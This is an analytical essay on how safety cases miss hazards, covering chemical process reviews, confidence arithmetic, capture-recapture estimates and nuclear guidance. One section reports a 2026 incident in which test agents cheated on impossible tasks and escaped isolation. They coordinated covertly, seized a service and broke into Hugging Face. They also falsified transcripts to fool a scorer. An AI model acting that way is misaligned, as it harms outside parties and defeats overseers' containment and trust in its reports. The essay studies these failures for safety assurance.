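Chemical companies have reviewed their processes for hazards for decades, and US regulations have required these reviews for some of the most dangerous processes since the early 1990s. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, drew on accidents investigated by the US Chemical Safety Board, where he worked. He found that companies continued to misapply the review techniques, which left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". He treats both missing a hazard and misjudging one as failures of the review.

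To test how complete the reviews were, someone has to find the review that a plant did before its accident and check whether it included that accident. Accident totals alone are not enough. Primatech, a consultancy, describes a study of 68 incidents that the board had investigated. About 40% happened in processes covered by the federal process safety rules. The rest may have happened in plants with no legal duty to do a review, and an accident at a plant that did no review is not evidence that reviews miss things.

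Another consultancy, the Process Improvement Institute, says its own reviews pass this test. It has led many thousands of hazard and operability studies, in which a team works through a plant and asks what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or a temperature rose. The firm sets conditions: an experienced leader, experts from the plant, reasonably up-to-date drawings and procedures, and a separate study of start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. When a plant meets these conditions, the firm says, the accidents that occur can be found in the report.

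The firm sells these studies, so its conclusion needs independent confirmation. If it is right, good reviews can produce nearly complete lists, and accidents still happen at plants that have them. In those cases, someone must have misjudged a listed hazard, left it unresolved or accepted the risk.

When the firm's studies did miss a scenario, it says, the usual reason was that the client had not agreed to include activities such as start-up. Nobody had asked the analysts to look at that part of the plant's operation, so the miss was not a failure to imagine the hazard. A cyber safety case that covers only deployment has the same weakness, and in 2026 an AI developer's models did serious harm before deployment.

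### Agents that attacked a company during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

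Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through an internal service that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

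These counts are approximate. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had around 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report.

OpenAI's own report describes a series of earlier signs:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
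| Mid-May | During training, agents began leaving one another notes in the internal service. | The notes grew into a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. | Around this time, an internal team observed the message board and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. | Staff traced it to a cyber test and advised that the test did not have to stop. |
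| 5 July | The service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. | Staff took the affected service offline and blocked the flaws they knew of. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents found another way to the internet. | OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. |

All three failures occurred. Uncontrolled network access was a listed hazard, since OpenAI says it designed its controls partly to prevent such access. But the company based those controls on its understanding of the threat at the time, and it misjudged what the agents could do to the service they were allowed to use.

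OpenAI also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them.

Cooperation among the agents is the hazard most likely to have been missing from the list. OpenAI calls it unexpected, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI now warns other organisations to stop assuming that attackers are limited by how well people can coordinate. Classifying this hazard as missing is less certain than in the Nimrod case, because it relies on what OpenAI wrote after the incident, while the Nimrod investigators had the original list of hazards.

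### Where the attack falls on the cyber template

A developer could have filled in the cyber template correctly without covering this attack. The table lists the claims that come closest to it.

| Claim | Would it have caught the attack? |
|---|---|
| C1.X: the case covers every major area of risk | Yes, if the branch for loss of control included break-ins by agents during tests |
| C1.1: deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk | No. The harm came before deployment, mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to deploy. |
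| C2.1: no uplift to attackers using conventional methods | No. There was no human attacker to uplift. |
| C2.2: no risk of novel attacks | Possibly, if the monitoring and the emergency protocol had applied during development |
| C3.x: the developer has selected the right risk models | Only if the developer had counted the agents themselves as a threat actor |
| C6.x: the test set-ups address the risk model | Only in part. Tests of many agents together could have revealed the danger, but would have needed strong containment. |
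| C7.1: the system scored no higher than an apprentice | Too late. A high score would have defeated the case, but the agents did the harm while taking the test. |

No malicious user was behind the attack, so it is a real instance of the gap in C2.1 that the password-guessing agent illustrated. It also falls between the cyber and loss-of-control branches. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

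C2.2 is the part of the template most likely to catch such an attack, because it does not require the developer to predict the method. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization, which is close to what Goemans and colleagues mean by a novel attack. But in the template, the monitoring takes place after deployment. Extending it to research would not have been enough by itself, because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on call let the test continue. The emergency protocol would also have needed a rule that such an alert stops the test.

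The harm came from the testing itself, which is the hardest part to fit into the template. Tests appear in the template only as a source of evidence, and no claim covers whether they are safe to run. Better support for C7.x may even make a test more dangerous, because C7.x requires testers to draw out the system's full abilities. To do this, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its public models have.

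To close this gap, a developer could add a claim beside C1.1, such as "testing this system does not pose unacceptable risk". The developer would support it with evidence about containment and monitoring, like the layers of protection that OpenAI later set out, and would need that evidence before running the tests that supply E7.1.

METR's findings also raise doubts about the test evidence, because the template relies on reviewers reading transcripts to check that the testers drew out the system's abilities (E8.1). Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These agents were trying to raise their scores, which would make the system look more capable and an inability claim harder to support. An agent trying to score low could use the same skill to make a deliberate failure look like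 a real inability.

The attack also shows why tests of single agents can mislead. METR reports that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own task on experiments to gain information for the group. A developer who tested one agent at a time would have scored each agent accurately but underestimated what hundreds could do together.

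### What accident records can support

None of this shows how often safety cases omit important hazards, because the evidence comes from investigations of accidents. It excludes hazards that a review found and engineers removed, as well as omitted hazards that never caused harm.

Even a complete record of accidents would be easy to misread, because the share caused by unlisted hazards can rise as an industry gets safer. Suppose that, without precautions, an industry's listed hazards would cause 100 accidents a year, and that its unlisted hazards cause 5. If precautions prevent 95% of the accidents from listed hazards, 5 of those remain, and unlisted hazards cause half of all accidents. If precautions prevent 99%, only 1 remains, and unlisted hazards cause 83% of all accidents, even though the list is no worse than before.

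Hindsight makes omissions look more obvious than they were. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw suspicious network activity and traced it to a test of hacking ability, where some suspicious activity is normal. They did not know it would lead to an attack on another company two weeks later. One of the outside investigators, who studies this kind of behaviour professionally, called what happened "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The omission in the Nimrod safety case is harder to excuse, because its own documents marked the work on the fatal hazard as unfinished.

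The Hugging Face attack is evidence about the template's structure, particularly about what a developer would miss by reusing its branches for stronger systems. It would be unfair to call it a failed inability case. Agents that can break into a well-defended company are far beyond the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, so a competent reviewer would have rejected a claim of inability for these models.

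Goemans and colleagues had also recognized the danger, but they left autonomous attacks to future research. They expected that developers could later combine inability arguments with a wider safety case that also evaluates alignment. By the classification used for the Nimrod, they had listed this hazard but left it open, and it caused harm less than two years later.

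## Whether the doubt about completeness can be measured

Accident records cannot show how often a list of hazards leaves out something important, so a developer who wants a number has to estimate the doubt about each list directly. Confidence in a claim is then a subjective probability, somebody's judgement of how likely the claim is to be true. Barrett and colleagues compare it with a weather forecast. A forecaster whose predictions of sun are wrong one time in 20 can predict sun tomorrow with 95% confidence. That figure comes from a long record of forecasts, but a developer who claims to have found all the important cyber risks has no such record and has to rely on expert opinion.

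### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to combine such figures. For a conclusion T that depends on a side-claim W and sub-claims S1 to Sn, they are:

- Product: P(T) = P(W) × P(S1) × … × P(Sn)
- Sum of doubts: 1 − P(T) ≤ [1 − P(W)] + [1 − P(S1)] + … + [1 − P(Sn)]

The product assumes that the premises are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The sum of doubts gives a lower bound on confidence, because the chance that at least one premise is false cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the sum of doubts does not need independence, though Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption of both methods.

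Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on their argument that a developer could detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days. Their invented figures give 48% confidence in detection, 81% in revision of the safety case and 56% in removal. Multiplying these gives roughly 20%. Adding the corresponding doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% gives more than 100%, so the lower bound on overall confidence is zero.

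They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. This fragment has seven components: three links from evidence to a claim, a side-claim for each link, and the side-claim that joins the three activities. If all seven are equally strong, each needs a confidence of about 99.3% by either method:

- p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927
- 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 0.9929

Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any claim in the fragment, which is only a small part of a full safety case.

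### Five completeness claims on one branch

The branch of the cyber template from C1.1 down to the test results contains five completeness claims: C2.x on the kinds of attack, C3.x on the risk models, C5.x on what makes a test adequate, C6.x on the test set-ups and C8.x on the sources of underelicitation. The table shows the confidence that remains if nothing else in the argument is in doubt.

| Confidence in each claim | Product | Lower bound from summed doubts |
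|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 50% |
| 95% | 77% | 75% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 99% |

If a developer is 99% confident in each of the five completeness claims, the remaining doubt adds up to 5%, which uses the whole allowance before counting any doubt about test results. The developer would need 99.8% confidence in each claim to leave four-fifths of the allowance for everything else. Goemans and colleagues left three of the five claims as assumptions. Even 95% confidence looks too high for C2.x, because an agent that guesses a password on its own initiative may fall outside both sub-claims.

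The independence assumption is doubtful because the same team probably drew up all five lists. A team that overlooked a risk model is more likely than most to have also overlooked a source of underelicitation. If so, multiplying the five confidence levels gives too low a figure. If the five claims were always true or false together, confidence in all of them would equal confidence in any one. With 95% confidence in each claim, overall confidence could therefore be anywhere from 75% to 95%, and nobody has measured how strongly such claims depend on one another.

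The problem gets worse as the argument grows. A developer who worked out all 42 risk models in the earlier example would need C5.x, C6.x and C8.x for each of them. Adding C2.x and C3.x makes 128 completeness claims. At 99% each, the product is about 28%. That is surely too low, because C8.x is the same general statement about underelicitation in every risk model, so the calculation counts one doubt 42 times.

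A low figure also does not mean that the system is probably dangerous. The calculation estimates the probability that the whole argument holds, and the system can be safe even if the argument fails.

Both methods reward leaving claims out, because every added claim brings some doubt. Barrett and colleagues note that thorough cases therefore tend to get lower figures. In the example above, a developer could raise the product from 77% to 100% by deleting the five completeness claims, even though the argument would still depend on them just as much. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by adjusting a figure by hand, but Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective.

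Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more reproducible source of figures. They had language models play the experts in the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The models estimated a 69% chance that D3.1, the objection that serious attacks may stay secret, would hold up. Over ten runs, the estimates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. That shows the procedure is repeatable, but the models could be consistently wrong. Seven of the template's eight defeaters received estimates between 62% and 73%, so the procedure did little to separate the serious doubts from the lesser ones.

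### Counterexamples from NASA

Other methods of calculating confidence also have problems. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques. For each one, they tried to reproduce the inventors' example, then looked for a variation that gave an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the 12. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no reproducible worked example and the third's example was unsuitable.

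Bloomfield and Rushby retell a counterexample about completeness from Graydon and Holloway. The argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, and its side-claim is that the hazard list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the technique lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A decision-maker who saw only the final figure would not know that the list was almost certainly incomplete.

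Another counterexample relies on the author's choice of how finely to divide a claim. Suppose an argument has two sub-claims, with confidence of 95% and 50%, and the method takes their average, 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger sub-claim into ten parts and gives each 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. A developer could do this in the cyber template by dividing phishing into ten risk models, which would hide a weak claim about software flaws. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and a tenth of the evidence should justify less confidence than the whole. But their answer depends on assessors lowering the figures for the smaller parts.

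Graydon and Holloway found empirical assessments of only two techniques. In one, 31 master's students rated steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of step. The students' ratings differed from the technique's results by about as much. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the students' answers to set the technique's parameters, and agreement between the students and the technique does not show that either was right. In the other assessment, 21 safety experts who had only watched a presentation about a technique were asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

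The 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* were more sceptical. One viewed quantitative methods favourably, 13 viewed them unfavourably, and five did neither. Practitioners may reject a sound method because it is unfamiliar or laborious, so their views are better evidence that few people will use these calculations than that the calculations are wrong. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone recommended them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

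### Numbers for comparing arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby have accepted part of this criticism. In December 2025 they wrote that they no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low figures and take little account of the argument's content. They still use the product where each claim depends on the one before. In the seven-day plan, for example, the developer can revise the safety case only after detecting the attack. The figures for revision and removal already assume that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent.

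For a division by hazard, their new method takes an average weighted by each part's share of the concern, then multiplies it by confidence in the side-claim. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from other cases, including both together. Confidence in the three sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80%:

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

With 99% confidence that the division is complete and its parts do not overlap, the result is 89.6%. With 50% confidence, it would be about 45%, so doubt about completeness lowers the whole result. They also use this point to answer the example of hazards A and B, where the new method would give 89.9% if confidence in the list were 99.9%, and about 0.009% if it were 0.01%. They add that reviewers would have rejected the second argument before calculating anything, because Assurance 2.0 requires an argument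 to be logically sound first.

Assessors still have to guess some of the numbers that represent completeness. Suppose confidence about "other cases" is 20%. If they account for 10% of the risk, the average confidence is 84.5%. If they account for 40% and the two named hazards share the rest in the same proportion as before, it is 63%. To choose between those weights, an assessor has to know how much risk lies outside the named hazards, which is the question they started with. When several completeness claims lie on one path, the new method multiplies by each of them, so five at 95% still reduce the confidence carried up that path by almost a quarter.

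Bloomfield and Rushby want such figures mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where to do more work. Slides from NCC Group (2024), for a panel talk by Bloomfield, also give the purpose as exploring "assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". Suppose a developer is 98% confident in its test results and 70% confident in its list of risk models, and multiplies the two to get about 69%. Perfect tests would raise this to 70%, while raising confidence in the list to 85% would raise it to about 83%. The developer should work on the list, and that would remain true even with fairly large errors in the figures.

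The risk is that people will base a decision on a figure meant only for comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that numbers can help: officials understood the words "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which a number might have prevented. But they also describe how, before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty, even though engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. A "77%" for completeness could similarly mislead the people who approve a release if they do not know where it came from.

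Their approach also lets confidence rise when different kinds of evidence support the same claim. If one method leaves a 5% doubt and an independent one leaves 10%, both fail 0.5% of the time. A developer could apply this to C3.x by using both STPA and attack records to search for risk models. But the gain depends on how independent the searches are. When confidence that the two methods are independent and different enough is 90%, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate an overall confidence of just under 90%, lower than the 95% for the better method alone.

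### Two teams and the routes that neither found

Capture-recapture, the method that Bloomfield tried on two chatbots' lists, uses the overlap between searches to estimate what both missed. Suppose two teams list risk models separately. One finds 20, the other finds 16, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's items, so if those items are typical, it found half of all the risk models there are. The estimated total is:

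20 × 16 / 10 = 32

Together the teams listed 26 different risk models, so an estimated six are on neither list. This figure comes from an observation that another pair of teams could repeat, unlike an expert's statement that the list is "95% complete".

As with the chatbots, shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If neither team knows anything about power plant control systems, both will miss attacks that depend on them. The lists, the overlap and the estimate of 32 would be the same whether there were two such attacks or 200.

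The formula also assumes that every risk model is equally easy to find, and differences in difficulty can cause a large error even if the teams have no background in common. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious risk models and a 10% chance of finding each of 40 obscure ones. On average, each team lists 22, and about 17 are on both lists. The formula then gives an estimated total of about 29. The teams have already found about 27, so their work looks almost finished, but the true total is 60 and about 33 are still missing.

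The estimate can also be too high. If one team studies attack records and the other traces how an agent could misuse its tools, their lists may overlap very little even if both are thorough. The two readers who looked for fallacies in the aircraft-spacing case agreed on only 4 of 29. If they found similar numbers, the formula gives a total of about 68, but one reader had stopped marking a recurring fallacy, which reduced the overlap. With short lists, small changes in the overlap also have a large effect on the estimate. If the two teams shared 12 risk models instead of 10, the estimated number missing would fall from six to about three, and if they shared eight, it would rise to 12.

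Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect the same document or program. The method suits inspections well because researchers can check the estimates against faults found in later testing, or use documents whose faults they already know. The estimates have usually been too low, and two inspectors have generally been too few to produce a reliable one. Estimates improve with four or more inspectors, and with versions of the formula that allow some faults to be harder to find than others.

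Risk models are a harder case than software faults. Two teams may disagree about whether "phishing" and "phishing a network administrator" are the same item, and a missing attack may go unnoticed until someone carries it out. The method also counts routes without measuring their risk, and one missing route could matter more than all the others. A developer can still use the estimate as a warning. If the estimated number of missing risk models is high and the teams searched in similar ways, the search should continue. An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence, because shared blind spots would produce it too.

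### What US nuclear regulators do without a number

US nuclear regulators do not put a probability on completeness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of doubt about a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the kind of calculation that the Reactor Safety Study pioneered. Two concern the numbers in the model and how the model works. The third, "completeness uncertainty", concerns contributors to risk that the model leaves out.

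Some omissions are known. A plant's analysts may have left out earthquakes, for example, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. When the plant's owner wants to use the model to justify a change, Drouin and colleagues give it several options:

- **Screen the omission out.** The owner shows that it cannot affect the decision. An avalanche is impossible in the middle of a desert, and a change that applies only while the plant is generating power does not affect the risk during shutdown.
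- **Bound it.** The owner takes the worst credible outcome, with a likelihood at least as high as is credible, and shows that the effect on the results is negligible.
- **Add it to the model.** If the omission could change the decision, the owner extends the analysis to cover it.
- **Narrow the proposal.** If the model does not cover fires, the owner can limit the change so that it does not affect any equipment that protects the plant from fire.

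If the owner leaves a gap without good reason, the regulator's staff probably won't accept the application as risk-based. They also ask for more justification as the calculated risk gets closer to the limit. The owner can add a precaution, such as a person who watches for fires, but has to show that it suits the danger. A fire watch may help with slow-growing fires but is useless against a high-energy electrical arc.

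A developer could treat known omissions from C3.x in the same way. It might screen out flooding attacks because they are already cheap to buy. If it has not tested phishing, it could bound the risk by estimating the harm if the system wrote a perfect message every time. If that harm is too great, it could test phishing properly or release the system only to vetted customers. Bounding is harder for cyber risk than for a reactor, though, because the same system could help with thousands of attacks at once and the worst credible total is not obvious.

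Drouin and colleagues say that screening and bounding work only for known sources of incompleteness. They leave the rest to other methods, such as safety margins, and also recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action. In bounding, an outcome counts as "credible" only if relevant experts can believe it and it has a sound technical basis, so an attack that no expert has imagined falls outside the bound. For a frontier AI system, the equivalents of a safety margin are conservative test thresholds and safeguards that work whatever the cause of the attack.

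### Quantified scenarios and the rest of the risk

Quantitative models of AI cyber misuse cover only the scenarios their developers chose. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine such models in 2025. Each divides a type of attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. The estimates come from human experts and from language models simulating experts, and a computer simulation combines them into a range of outcomes.

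These ranges reflect doubt about the nine scenarios but not about whether there should be a tenth. Adding up the results and calling the sum "total cyber risk" would therefore count every unlisted scenario as zero. A developer could partly correct for this with loss records. If the nine types of attack accounted for 60% of past losses, dividing the sum by 0.6 would allow for the other known types, provided that AI affected them to a similar degree. The correction would still miss any new type of attack, because it has no share of past losses.
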